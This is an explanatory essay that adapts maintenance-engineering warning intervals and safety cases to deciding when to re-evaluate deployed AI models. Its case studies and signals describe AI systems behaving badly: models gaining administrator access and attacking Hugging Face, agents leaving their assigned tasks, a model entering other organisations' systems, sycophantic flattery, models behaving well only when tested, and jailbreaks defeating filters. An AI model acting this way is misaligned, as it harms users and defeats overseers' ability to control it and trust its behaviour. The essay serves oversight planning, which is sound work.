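If a coding assistant slowly learns to believe its users and its refusal rate falls by half a percentage point a month, a developer who measures that rate now and then will see the problem months before it becomes serious. The retailer had no such warning in April, when an update from its provider changed its assistant's behaviour overnight. Re-evaluating when a measurement looks bad would therefore protect the coding assistant's users but do little for the retailer.

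### From the first sign to the failure

Engineers measure warning by the P-F interval, the time from when a developing failure can first be detected (P, for potential failure) to when it happens (F, for functional failure). In Reliabilityweb, maintenance specialist Gary West gives the example of a structure held together by twelve bolts that the operator can't see. The structure may collapse if any four come undone. The engineers judge that it would collapse two years after the first bolt starts to loosen, so the P-F interval is two years. An inspector who checks the bolts every year will get two chances to notice the problem, but one who checks every three years may get none.

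Both ends of the interval depend partly on choice. NAVAIR's *Guidelines for the Naval Aviation Reliability-Centered Maintenance Process* (2005), a US Navy manual, advises engineers to define F precisely, for example as the crack length at which they would refuse to fly. They can inspect less often if they set P at the earliest detectable sign, but setting it later lets them keep the part in service longer in exchange for more frequent inspections. The coding assistant's developer would face the same choice. If it investigates when the refusal rate falls to 98%, it has six months before the rate drops below its 95% limit. If it waits until 96%, it has two months.

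Maintenance based on a part's condition works only if the part gives a clear sign before it fails and the time from that sign to failure, called the P-F interval, is fairly consistent. Inspectors must also be able to check at shorter intervals than this and have enough time left to act when they find the sign. Wear in a rotating part, for instance, may show up as lost metal, vibration or heat, and engineers can choose whichever sign gives the longest and steadiest warning.

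Consistent warning times matter because engineers have to set one inspection interval for many copies of a part. In NAVAIR's example, three copies give 650, 700 and 920 hours of warning. These times are close enough to set an interval, and if a failure could kill someone, the manual's rule is to use the shortest. If warning times vary too widely to have a dependable minimum, engineers need an earlier sign or a different kind of protection.

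Whether a warning comes early enough depends on how long the response takes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models gained administrator access to an internal system twelve days before their main attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later took eight days to agree terms with outside investigators, who then spent six days on site. At that pace, an outside review prompted by the administrator access would have ended after the attack began. Cutting off the models' access would have been much quicker. A company can therefore use a short warning well if it restricts a model first and re-evaluates it afterwards.

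NAVAIR defines condition-based maintenance as a "periodic or continuous inspection" for signs of failure. It usually still involves a schedule, because engineers inspect on fixed dates and repair only what the inspection shows to be failing. Even a sensor that monitors a part continuously is, in effect, inspecting it at very short intervals.

Triggered re-evaluation often depends on scheduled checks, because a trigger based on measurements needs a schedule for measuring. If the retailer replays its stored conversations every night and calls in experts only when the answers look odd, the replay is scheduled and the full re-evaluation is triggered. The disagreement is therefore over whether experts should ever do a full re-evaluation when the light checks look normal. Some triggers work without a schedule, such as a rule to test every new version before release, because the developer knows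 when it makes the change.

A part may be equally likely to start failing at any age and still take about 700 hours to fail once it has started, so failure curves do not show how much warning a failure gives.

### How often to check

Suppose a sign appears 90 days before harm, and a company needs 30 days to re-evaluate the model and fix the problem. The usable warning is then 60 days, because a check that finds the sign later leaves fewer than 30 days to act. Suppose also that each check catches 80% of the problems detectable at the time.

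Call the usable warning W, the time between checks I, and the chance that one check catches a problem θ. If the company checks at least once during the warning, it gets about W/I chances, and the share of problems it misses is

(1 − θ)^(W/I).

If the checks are further apart than the warning, some problems develop entirely between two checks. The share the company catches is then

θ × W/I.

With monthly checks and 60 days of usable warning, the company gets two chances to catch a problem. Each check has a 20% chance of missing it, so the chance that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. With checks every six months, only one problem in three has a check fall within its 60 days, so the company catches about 27% of problems. If the usable warning is only five days, even monthly checks catch only about 13%.

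| Usable warning | Caught by weekly checks | Caught by monthly checks | Caught by six-monthly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | More than 99% | 96% | 27% |
| 5 days | 57% | 13% | 2% |

If a company has 60 days of warning, switching from monthly checks to one every six months cuts testing to a sixth, but the company misses 73% of problems instead of 4%. With five days of warning, neither schedule offers much protection.

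Engineers can also work out how often to check from the share of problems they are willing to miss. If that share is m and each check catches a problem with probability θ, they need ln(m)/ln(1 − θ) checks during the warning period. In West's example, an inspector notices a loose bolt 90% of the time, and the owner will accept only one chance in 100,000 of a collapse. The formula gives five inspections over the two-year warning period, or one about every five months. A common rule of thumb is to inspect at half the P-F interval, which here means once a year. Two yearly inspections would miss one loosening bolt in 100, which is 1,000 times more than the owner will accept. The formula is conservative because it assumes that a bolt has already started to loosen.

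All these figures assume that checks are independent, so that a problem missed in May has the same 80% chance of being caught in June. This is doubtful for AI. If the retailer's test always catches four of five equally common kinds of problem and never catches the fifth, it also catches 80% of problems, but repeating it will never catch the other 20%. A real test probably misses between 4% and 20% of problems after two checks. The retailer can get closer to 4% by changing the questions, the testers or the method between rounds.

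Light checks are also more useful when their results are independent. Suppose a nightly check catches 30% of problems and there are five days of usable warning. Five independent checks would catch 83%, while a much better test run once a month would catch 13%. Replaying the same two hundred conversations every night would catch far less than 83%, but a fresh random sample of each day's conversations would do better.

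A harder difficulty is that nobody knows the warning time, W, for most AI problems. NAVAIR gives a way to estimate it from experience. If checks are further apart than the warning, W is roughly (α/θ) × I, where α is the share of problems that the checks found before they became failures, θ is the share of detectable problems that one check catches, and I is the time between checks. Suppose a company tests every 90 days with a test that catches 80% of detectable problems, and it caught a fifth of its problems in time. Its usable warning was about 23 days, so it should test at least every three weeks or find an earlier sign. The estimate requires a reasonable number of past failures and an accurate figure for θ, and few AI companies have published either.

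### Failures that nobody notices

Hidden failures have no visible effect until something else goes wrong. Lienhardt, Hugues and colleagues, in *Failure-Finding Frequency for a Repairable System subject to Hidden Failures*, give the example of an aircraft's standby radio. If it fails, the crew won't notice while the main radio works, so someone has to test it at intervals. The paper, by engineers at Airbus and researchers in Toulouse, cites an estimate that up to 40% of the ways a complex system can fail are hidden, and that up to a third of its maintenance tasks may be checks for such failures.

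Many AI safeguards can fail unnoticed, like the standby radio. If a filter that blocks requests about weapons stops working, ordinary users and sales staff won't notice, because the filter would never have blocked ordinary requests. To detect the failure, someone has to send it a request that it should block.

The right interval for this test depends on how often the filter fails and how much downtime the company can accept. Suppose the filter fails at a constant rate of λ per day and the company tests it every τ days. If failures are rare, the chance of one between two tests is about λτ. The failure comes halfway through the interval on average, so the filter is then down for half of it. The share of time that the filter is down is therefore

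U ≈ λτ/2.

If the filter fails once in 1,000 days on average and the company accepts it being down 1% of the time, the test interval τ is 2 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 20 days. EPRI's *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance* (2002), a guide for nuclear power plants, uses the same formula for standby equipment. A motor that fails once in 20 years on average and is tested every three months would be unable to start about 0.6% of the time.

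The filter fails only about once in three years, but it needs a test every three weeks because a failure lasts until somebody finds it. With yearly tests, the filter would be down about 16% of the time. EPRI also points out that testing more often does not change how many failures occur in the long run. A manager who judged the tests by the number of faults they found would therefore miss the benefit of more frequent testing, which is that each fault lasts for less time.

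The 20-day figure is based on a perfect test and an immediate repair. If each test independently catches only 80% of failures, those it misses last for at least another interval, and the company would have to test about every 13 days to stay within the same limit.

Whether 1% is acceptable depends on what happens while the filter is down. NAVAIR multiplies the chance of a hidden failure by the chance of the event the protection is meant for. If 300 people a year make a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, at random times, about three of them will try while the filter is down. For most companies that would be too many. This calculation also underestimates the risk from attackers. An aircraft's main radio is no more likely to fail because the standby is dead, but attackers can keep trying until a filter fails and then tell others.

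A failure can stay hidden for a long time. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for eleven months on its exchanges with contractors. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to Constantin. If the traffic was steady, a test every 20 days would have found the failure within about eight million exchanges. But the test would have had to go through the contractors' platform, because the filter could have worked every time on the public chatbot.

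This gap also differed from the random failures in the formula because it had existed since Anthropic first deployed models with these filters, in May 2025. A company that installs a safeguard should therefore test it immediately on every route to the model, and again whenever it adds a route. The 20-day tests would then be for faults that arise later.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one well-documented case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because of a problem that had got past testing before release. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users and also encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI describes the case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

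The first sign came before the release, when some of the expert testers who try out each new OpenAI model in conversation felt that this one's behaviour was slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy, and several were more concerned about a change in tone. The results of OpenAI's automated tests were generally good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but its release process did not include a test for it. OpenAI decided to release the update.

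The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it recognised that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took about three days from the start of the release to recognise the problem, and about five to fix it fully.

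That is a fast response, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Not all of them used the new model in those five days, and most who did were probably not harmed. Still, a problem in a product with this many users can affect many people before the company finishes reading its feedback.

More frequent testing would not have helped much. OpenAI had tested the model before release, following perhaps the most widely accepted trigger, a new version. Those tests did not measure sycophancy, so repeating them would have given the same reassuring results. An evaluation scheduled every three months would have had about a 6% chance of falling within the five days, and it would have found nothing without a sycophancy test.

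Another weakness of the trial with users was that OpenAI judged it partly by the same kind of rating it had used to train the model. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and it believes this helped make the model too agreeable. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and score better on a test based on those ratings. A useful second check would have measured something the training had not rewarded.

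OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call" and promised to let testers' impressions block a release even when the figures look good. This rule might have given several days or weeks of warning. It is hard to know how often it would also have stopped a harmless update. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year, but it does not say in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about a model that turned out well.

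### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

Three overlapping faults made Claude worse in the summer of 2025. They were in the systems that ran the models; Anthropic had not changed the models themselves. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its running notice to customers, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

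| Fault | Models | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4, with a greater effect from August 29 |
| Wrongly configured servers corrupted some answers | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | August 25 to 28 |
| The same configuration fault | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
| A compiler fault made the system choose worse words | Haiku 3.5 and some requests to other models | August 26 to September 5 |

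For more than three weeks, the routing fault affected a small percentage of requests to Sonnet 4. The share then rose to a peak of 16% on August 31. By late August, developers were sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September and announced on September 9 that it had fixed two faults. On September 12, 38 days after the first fault began, it announced that it had found the causes of all the reported problems and put fixes in place.

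Anthropic had a P-F interval of 24 days if P is August 5 and F is August 29, when the routing fault began to affect many more people. That would have been plenty of time, since Anthropic fixed the fault within days of opening an incident. But its own checks did not detect the sign, and it credited detailed reports from users with helping it find the faults.

A small fault is hard to see in a small sample. Suppose it spoils 1% of answers at random, and a company replays 200 conversations. On average two answers will be spoiled, which looks much like normal performance, and there is a 13% chance that none will be. The company could send more requests, or check for a more specific symptom than poor quality, such as odd characters in an English answer. The three faults also had different symptoms on different kinds of hardware, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

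Anthropic responded by promising more sensitive evaluations, in more places, and better tools for following up users' reports. Mike Hearn, a critic quoted by InfoQ, thought this relied too much on evaluations and said Anthropic seemed to lack unit tests, which are small automatic checks that one piece of software does its job. He has a good point when the problem is a compiler fault. A check that the system picks the most likely word when it should would be cheaper than hundreds of judged conversations and give a much clearer result. But it would not detect a change in the model's character like the one in GPT-4o.

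A full safety evaluation would probably have missed these faults too. If the evaluators had tested the model on their own servers, it would have performed normally, because the weights were sound. To catch the faults, they would have had to send requests the way customers did, during the weeks when the faults were present.

The promised improvements did not prevent a similar episode the next spring. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes made its programming tool worse in March and April 2026. On March 4, Anthropic reduced how long the models thought by default, and it reversed this after 34 days. From March 26, a fault repeatedly deleted a model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and Anthropic fixed it after 15 days. On April 16, an instruction to write less lowered the quality of the tool's code, and Anthropic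 reversed it after 4 days.

Users began complaining in early March, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Many of its staff used a different version of the tool from the public one. Its usual tests had also shown no harm from the instruction to write less, but when it later ran a broader set, one showed a 3% drop.

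Before Anthropic shortened the thinking time, its tests showed that answers would be slightly less intelligent but users would wait much less. It accepted the tradeoff because it thought most users would prefer it, but they did not. A measurement gives warning only if the people who read it understand how much the change will matter.

Better detection could have given earlier warning. Stella Laurenzo, a user outside the company, analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude had begun to edit code sooner and research it less, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but it describes largely the same symptoms. Anthropic later had two of its models review the code that contained the deletion fault. Given all the relevant code, the newer model, Opus 4.7, found the fault, and Opus 4.6 did not. A fault that nobody could practically detect in March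 was therefore detectable in April, before it affected any user.

These episodes mostly concern quality, and a dangerous change might be easier or harder to spot. It could be easier because companies check more carefully for answers that help with weapons than for dull ones. But millions of people notice when a chatbot gets worse at its job, while someone who finds it has become better at helping with a crime has no reason to complain.

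### Trouble that comes without warning

A sudden misuse may leave no time between the first detectable sign (P) and the failure (F). Someone who wants help with a weapon might need only one conversation, and the day before, the model will behave just as it did when evaluators tested it. There may be signs outside the model, such as failed attempts from the same account or a forum post explaining a new trick, but an attacker who works out the trick alone and succeeds the first time leaves neither. If the developer has published the model's weights, the attacker can also run a private copy that the developer can't monitor.

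A capability that testers find late resembles a hidden failure. Suppose a model could already help plan a serious cyberattack when it was released, but the evaluators' prompts were too weak to reveal this. The model does not get worse after release, so there is no decline to measure. Regular tests with new methods give evaluators a better chance of finding the capability before attackers do. If evaluators wait for a sign instead, the first one may be an attack.

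Companies may learn of an incident only by searching old records. Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that an early version of a model had got into other organisations' systems in January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

A model that recognised tests and behaved well only during them would be even harder to catch, because it would show no warning signs while being evaluated. The results of light checks could look normal until the failure, and running the checks more often would not help.

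Engineers already deal with failures that give no warning. If such a failure could threaten safety and no inspection can reduce the risk enough, NAVAIR does not let them simply accept it. If the part wears out, they can replace it at a fixed age. If it doesn't, they can redesign the equipment, add a backup or restrict how people use it. The retailer's refund limit is a similar safeguard. A check on its server blocks large refunds, so a stranger who takes control of the assistant without warning can steal only small sums at a time.

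A gradual release can give a developer warning it would not otherwise get. If a developer gives a new version to 1% of its users for a week, a fault harms far fewer people while the developer looks for it. Anthropic promised gradual releases after the problems with its programming tool. Gradual releases have limits, though. OpenAI's small trial of GPT-4o gave the company time, but the company was measuring the wrong thing. A slow release also does little against a capability that only one user in a million will try to misuse, because that user may not be in the first 1%.

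The warnings in these cases ranged from none to several weeks, even though the cases involved only a few companies. The intervals in NAVAIR's example varied far less, from 650 to 920 hours. Following the manual's advice to plan for the shortest interval would here mean planning for no warning. For severe harms, a developer therefore needs to test before each release and limit what the model can do, in addition to any monitoring that might trigger a later re-evaluation.

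## Which signals could justify a re-evaluation?

In an ordinary week, the retailer's staff might see a jump in refunds, a rude answer that a customer posted online, a price change from the provider and a new model from one of the provider's rivals. They can't retest the assistant after every one, so they need a way to tell which ones matter.

A signal justifies a re-evaluation when it undermines an assumption behind the judgment that the model was safe. When the retailer judged its assistant safe in March, it assumed a particular model version, a low refund limit, messages without attachments and customers who didn't ask about medicines. The price change affects none of these assumptions. The jump in refunds might mean that strangers have learned to manipulate the assistant, so it is worth investigating.

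Nobody can apply this standard unless the assumptions are written down. Google DeepMind's argument that its model could not scheme against its overseers was meant to cover the model's "immediate successors" for four months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that the company did not tie this limit to anything measurable. The paper says such arguments should state the model versions, uses and capability levels beyond which they no longer hold, because otherwise an argument "degrades silently" as the system changes.

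A signal undermines an assumption more the likelier it is if the assumption has failed than if it still holds. The odds of failure should be multiplied by that ratio. Suppose the retailer puts the chance that its assistant has become easy to manipulate at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. It then finds three refunds to people who never ordered anything, and thinks this is twenty times likelier if the assistant has become easy to manipulate than if it hasn't. The odds become 20 to 19, or about 51%. A rude answer that is equally likely in both cases leaves the chance at 5%. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument weighed its evidence in the same way, but gave their verdicts in words because they thought figures would be too subjective.

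### Safety cases and their indicators

Engineers in many industries already use safety cases to record what their safety judgments depend on. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that engineers are supposed to maintain it from the start of development until they retire the system. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes its usual form as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

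UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires companies to attach safety performance indicators to these claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and if the measurement crosses it, the company has to treat the claim as false. For example, the retailer might claim that its assistant resists hidden instructions, measure the share of planted instructions it follows, and set the threshold at 5%.

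Leading indicators change before a serious loss, whereas lagging indicators record losses after they happen. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of a self-taxiing aircraft. It may stray from the centreline before it runs off the side of the runway, so engineers who count these deviations could notice a problem before an accident. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 does not let companies rely on lagging indicators alone. It also advises them to compare the two kinds so they can correct leading indicators that predict badly.

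Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues applied these ideas to AI in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024). Companies in other industries typically write a safety case before deployment and rarely revise it afterwards, partly because revision is slow and expensive. The paper proposes a system that partly automates revision. It combines safety performance indicators with "checkable" arguments, which software can compare with up-to-date records of the AI system. When the system changes or an indicator crosses its threshold, the software can show which claims are in doubt, and people then decide whether the evidence still supports them.

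For example, a developer might claim that its model is safe because it can't carry out a difficult cyberattack. If the model's score on a light cybersecurity test rises above the threshold, the software would flag that claim and every broader claim that depends on it. The developer would first repeat the demanding cybersecurity tests, and would need a full re-evaluation only if the results cast doubt on the main claim that the model is safe.

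A company may also have to act before it knows the cause. Ratiu and colleagues suggest that the operator of a fleet of self-driving cars could slow the cars, keep them out of certain areas or take them all off the road. The retailer could similarly lower the refund limit, stop the assistant from reading attachments or switch it off.

An indicator can look normal even when the claim it is meant to check is false. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released its GPT-4o update, so no sycophancy score could cross a threshold. Ratiu and colleagues propose that if a serious loss occurs without a warning from any of the indicators for the narrower claims, the company should assume that its set of indicators is incomplete.

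*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that continuous monitoring can produce more evidence than a company can process, and that no common standards exist for managing that evidence or revising the arguments. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their method on a template for a safety case about cyberattacks. The example makes the proposal concrete but doesn't show how many real problems the indicators would catch.

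### A proposal for models in internal use

Companies need good internal signals for models they haven't released, because these models have no customers to complain and few outside researchers to find flaws. Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for when developers should update the safety case for an unreleased model.

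The proposal covers harm by a model acting on its own and by employees who misuse one. It asks developers to assess three things:

- **Means:** whether the model or employee is capable of causing the harm, including without anyone noticing. Signals include better scores on tests of software engineering or AI research.
- **Motive:** whether they are inclined to cause it. For a model, signals include cheating on tasks and bad behaviour in staged situations where it appears that nobody is watching.
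- **Opportunity:** whether they could get the chance. Signals include new permissions, more people with access and gaps in monitoring.

A model falls under the proposal if it is riskier than any the developer has released, for example because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. The developer must update the safety case within 14 days if the risk from means, motive or opportunity has increased, or a significant, unforeseen incident has occurred. If only part of the case is in doubt, the developer can update just that part. The developer must also report every three months, in case many small changes have added up to a large one.

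Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on a model's lack of means to weaken first, because models keep getting more capable. A developer that relies on such an argument should therefore watch capability scores most closely. If it relies instead on the model's lack of opportunity, it should regularly have people try to get around its controls.

The proposal's fourteen-day deadline for a report may be too long in an emergency. If OpenAI had noticed immediately when one of its models gained administrator access to an internal system, the report would still have been due two days after the main attack on Hugging Face began. The deadline covers only the report, so a developer would need a separate rule for restricting the model in the meantime. The report can also rely on recent evaluations that are still valid, so it may not require new tests.

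The proposal says that minor changes, such as adding a single tool, don't by themselves bring a model under its rules. This is sensible for a tool that reads a calendar, but a developer might also count open internet access as a single tool, even though it would give the model far more opportunity to cause harm.

### Changes to the model or its setting

A company can usually test changes to its own system before they affect anyone. It needs a record of the model version, the model's tools and permissions, and how much computation the model can use for each answer. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, gives a longer list that includes software dependencies, new tasks and new kinds of user.

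It recommends assessing the likely effect of every change that could matter for safety. A minor change may need only a targeted test, while a robot that gains more physical power may need a new evaluation of the whole system. For the retailer, the closest equivalent to that added power is a higher refund limit, which should lead to thorough adversarial testing of the refund system. A small change to the assistant's greeting would need only a replay of stored conversations. If an operator lets a model use more computation, evaluators should repeat the dangerous-capability tests at the new limit.

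Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger. A provider would have to fully re-evaluate a model if its capabilities or refusals changed greatly, or if a new dangerous capability appeared. If the model's behaviour drifted in other ways, the provider would update its documentation. If it changed a component, such as a filter, tool or system prompt, it would disclose the change within a fixed period.

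This would tell the retailer about many changes it can't see now. But disclosure alone isn't enough for a new tool or permission, which should lead to at least a targeted test.

Customers often can't easily see the changes a provider makes. Eight of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied publish release notes, but only two explicitly flag changes that matter for safety. None of the seven that also run a chatbot disclose exactly which model version the chatbot uses, so the retailer can't assume that its assistant runs on the same model as the provider's chatbot. Replicate, a hosting company, gives customers better information by identifying each deployed model with a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can later confirm that the model is identical to the one it tested.

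Researchers who list possible changes can overlook the ones a company doesn't control, such as the provider's April update. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) draws 43 audit requirements from 74 publications. When 128 practitioners assessed them, their comments led to one more requirement, which covers external components and suppliers.

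A retirement notice usually gives the longest warning, about three months in the two cases Facchini could check. The retirement date can depend on where customers get the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10. Customers get no notice when a provider keeps the same model but changes how it runs.

A developer could wait for signs that a new version is much more capable before testing it fully. Stelling and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind's framework for taking this approach, because a jump in capability may already be too large for the company's safeguards by the time anyone notices it. Fully testing every new version avoids this delay but takes more of the evaluators' time.

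### Shifts on a fixed set of prompts

Customers may be able to detect unannounced changes to a model by sending it the same prompts at regular intervals. They can measure how often it refuses harmful requests, agrees with users' false statements, misreports its own actions or treats similar people differently.

The right follow-up depends on what has changed. If the model refuses fewer harmful requests, evaluators should test how easily an attacker can get dangerous help. If it has become more sycophantic, they should test long conversations, including some with users who are angry or distressed. More false reports about its own work would justify testing it as an agent with tools and comparing its account with records of what it did. A change in bias calls for an audit with more names and situations.

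Anyone with access to the model can run these checks if the provider's terms allow it. A nightly check can detect a sudden change within a day of release, and a developer can run the same check before release. Results so far are mixed. Facchini's repeated prompts revealed a shift in gpt-4.1 that OpenAI hadn't documented, but Anthropic's usual tests missed the instruction that made its programming tool write worse code.

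Companies also need to know what a normal result looks like. Participants in the US institute's workshops told Rao and colleagues that companies needed baselines and "deviation thresholds" for deciding when to act. They also lacked reliable correct answers to check results against. Refusals are fairly easy to count, but people may disagree about whether an answer is sycophantic or just polite.

A change in behaviour isn't necessarily a safety problem. If a retailer's assistant starts writing shorter sentences, the retailer should find out what changed, but it has much less reason to call in experts than if the assistant had begun to reveal customers' addresses. Normal test results give only limited reassurance, partly because some models can detect that they are being tested.

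### Patterns in live use

Developers can monitor how often their filters flag conversations, which accounts they ban and what users complain about. Companies that deploy another developer's model see their own customers' complaints, but usually not the developer's flags or bans. Flags and bans can come before any harm if the attempted misuse failed, while complaints usually come after a problem has reached users.

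The number of flags is hard to interpret because it may rise when attackers become more active, the filter improves or the model gains users. A developer should therefore compare flags per thousand conversations and read a sample of the flagged conversations. It should also investigate if a busy service produces no flags. This check might have revealed that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for its contractors.

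When a developer bans an account for seeking help with a weapon, it can check whether the same prompts would work on its current models. This would directly test the assumption that the safeguards stop such requests. But usage data can't establish for certain what a user intended, and one workshop participant said that many organisations don't monitor for violations such as the generation of child abuse material.

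Complaints helped reveal the problems with GPT-4o and Claude, but they are a biased sample. A workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that users would probably ignore pop-up surveys or answer only if they were unhappy. Users may also not report errors that benefit them, such as a refund issued by mistake.

Random checks can find such errors even if nobody complains. *REFINE* (2026) describes an AI system that sorts a company's security alerts and closes those it classifies as harmless. The company checks a sample of the closed alerts, and a single real threat among them immediately starts a new round of improvement, as does a significant fall in accuracy. These triggers lead to an update rather than a safety evaluation, but the retailer could use the same approach. If one refund in 500 is wrong and a clerk checks 50 at random each day, the clerk will find the first error after about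 ten days on average.

### Weakened safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. How much it matters depends on why the developer considers the model safe. If the developer argues that the model isn't capable of helping with a weapon, a jailbreak does little to undermine that argument. If the developer argues that the model could help but filters would stop it, the same jailbreak may undermine the whole safety case.

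The developer should first try the jailbreak through every route people can use to reach the model, then try variations, since blocking one exact wording may leave the underlying weakness in place. If it can't restore the safeguard quickly, it needs to decide whether the model is still safe enough without it. That decision may require a full re-evaluation, even though the model hasn't changed.

Everyone, including attackers, can see a published jailbreak. A company with a bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, may learn of a weakness before the public does, but its customers may not find out unless the company tells them. The retailer could ask its provider to disclose any serious weakness that affects the assistant, even if the provider has to withhold the details.

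METR's visit to Anthropic, described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, is good evidence that outsiders can find weaknesses that haven't yet caused a known incident. Each vulnerability the evaluator found could lead to a specific repair and follow-up test. A switched-off filter is much less obvious, so companies need to send regular test requests to find one.

### Incidents and near misses

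An incident can be an early warning for others who use the same model or a similar one, though it comes too late for the people it harms. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, so any company using that model as an agent had reason to question whether its own agents would stay within their assigned tasks. The company could have given them an impossible task in a secure test environment to see whether they looked for ways to cheat.

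Different companies' models can share flaws. In Facchini's audit, models from all five providers favoured founders from elite universities, so finding this bias in one model would have been a good reason to check the others for it. Rare dangerous behaviour may be less widely shared than this common bias.

Near misses can undermine an assumption without causing a loss. Suppose the assistant tries to pay a stranger far more than its limit and the server blocks the payment. The server's check worked, but the assistant failed to resist manipulation. If the retailer records only successful thefts, it won't notice that it now depends on a single safeguard. Delaney and colleagues want developers to set a low threshold for reporting worrying behaviour by their models.

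Even an incident that doesn't involve AI can be relevant. In its argument, Google DeepMind assumed that ordinary oversight would prevent a model from causing severe harm unless the model was exceptionally good at avoiding detection. The external reviewers pointed to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty software update crashed computers around the world. The update went through a trusted channel and ordinary controls failed to stop it, so nobody had to hide anything. The outage happened before Google DeepMind published its argument, so developers should compare their assumptions with past incidents as well as new ones.

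Companies may not hear about incidents involving other companies' models. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that incident monitoring depended heavily on news coverage and that companies had little incentive to report problems. Some laws now require reports. Delaney and colleagues note that California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a report to a government may not reach other companies in time for them to test their own models.

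### Developments outside the company

New techniques for improving a model's performance can make an old test result unreliable. Anthropic once re-tested every six months partly because it could not measure these gains directly. A developer could roughly measure them by trying each important new technique on a frozen copy of its model. If the score on a light test rose by more than the safety case allowed for, the developer would repeat the full capability tests with the new technique.

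Published research on new techniques can give an early warning if developers try a technique before attackers do. A company's own logs won't draw attention to this research, so someone has to follow it. The EU's Code of Practice lists materially better evaluation methods as one of the grounds for updating a model's safety report.

New threats can change the risk without affecting the AI model. Suppose that, in a risk model of the kind Jackson and colleagues discuss, there is a 10% chance that a group attempts an attack this year, a 20% chance that the AI model then gives it enough help, and a 5% chance that the defences then fail. Multiplied together, these give a 0.1% chance of a successful attack. If researchers discover a weakness that doubles the chance of the defences failing, the overall risk doubles to 0.2%. Testing the AI model again would add little, but the developer should reconsider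 whether the higher risk is acceptable.

A company may also discover that its original evidence was weaker than it thought. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic at least twice accidentally rewarded or penalised models' written reasoning during training. Such training could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good without changing what it does. Anthropic was uncertain how much one of these mistakes had affected Claude Mythos Preview. If a safety case relies on reading a model's reasoning, a mistake like this is a reason to test whether the reasoning can still be trusted.

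### From an assumption to a deadline

The retailer could have prepared for its provider's April update by working through one of its assumptions. All the figures in this example are invented.

The refund system and the privacy of customers' data both depend on the assumption that the assistant follows no more than 2% of the instructions that strangers hide in emails.

One signal comes from a nightly test in which a program sends a test copy of the assistant 100 newly written emails with hidden instructions and counts how many of the instructions it follows.

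The retailer acts if the assistant follows six or more. At the old rate of 2%, this would happen by chance on about one night in 65, so the program immediately sends a second batch to confirm the result. If the update had raised the true rate to 10%, the first night's batch would have had a 94% chance of reaching the threshold.

If the second batch also crosses the threshold, the first response is for staff to approve every refund themselves. This limits losses before anyone knows the cause.

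Experts test the assistant by trying to manipulate it through every channel it can read. They also check whether it reveals other customers' data, because the same weakness could cause both problems.

Staff approval protects the refunds but not the data, so the experts need a deadline. Suppose a stranger tries to obtain another customer's data about once a month and now succeeds 10% of the time. The chance of a leak over two weeks is then about 5%. The retailer decides to accept no more than that, so it gives the experts two weeks. If they haven't finished by then, the assistant loses access to customer records until they have.

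Without that last rule, the retailer could miss the deadline and carry on as before. The rule also gives managers a reason to make time for the test if they want the assistant back in full service.

The nightly check would have caught the April update, but it would not have warned the retailer about attachments in May, since none of the test emails had any. The retailer needs a separate rule to test new permissions before it grants them.

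### How the signals compare

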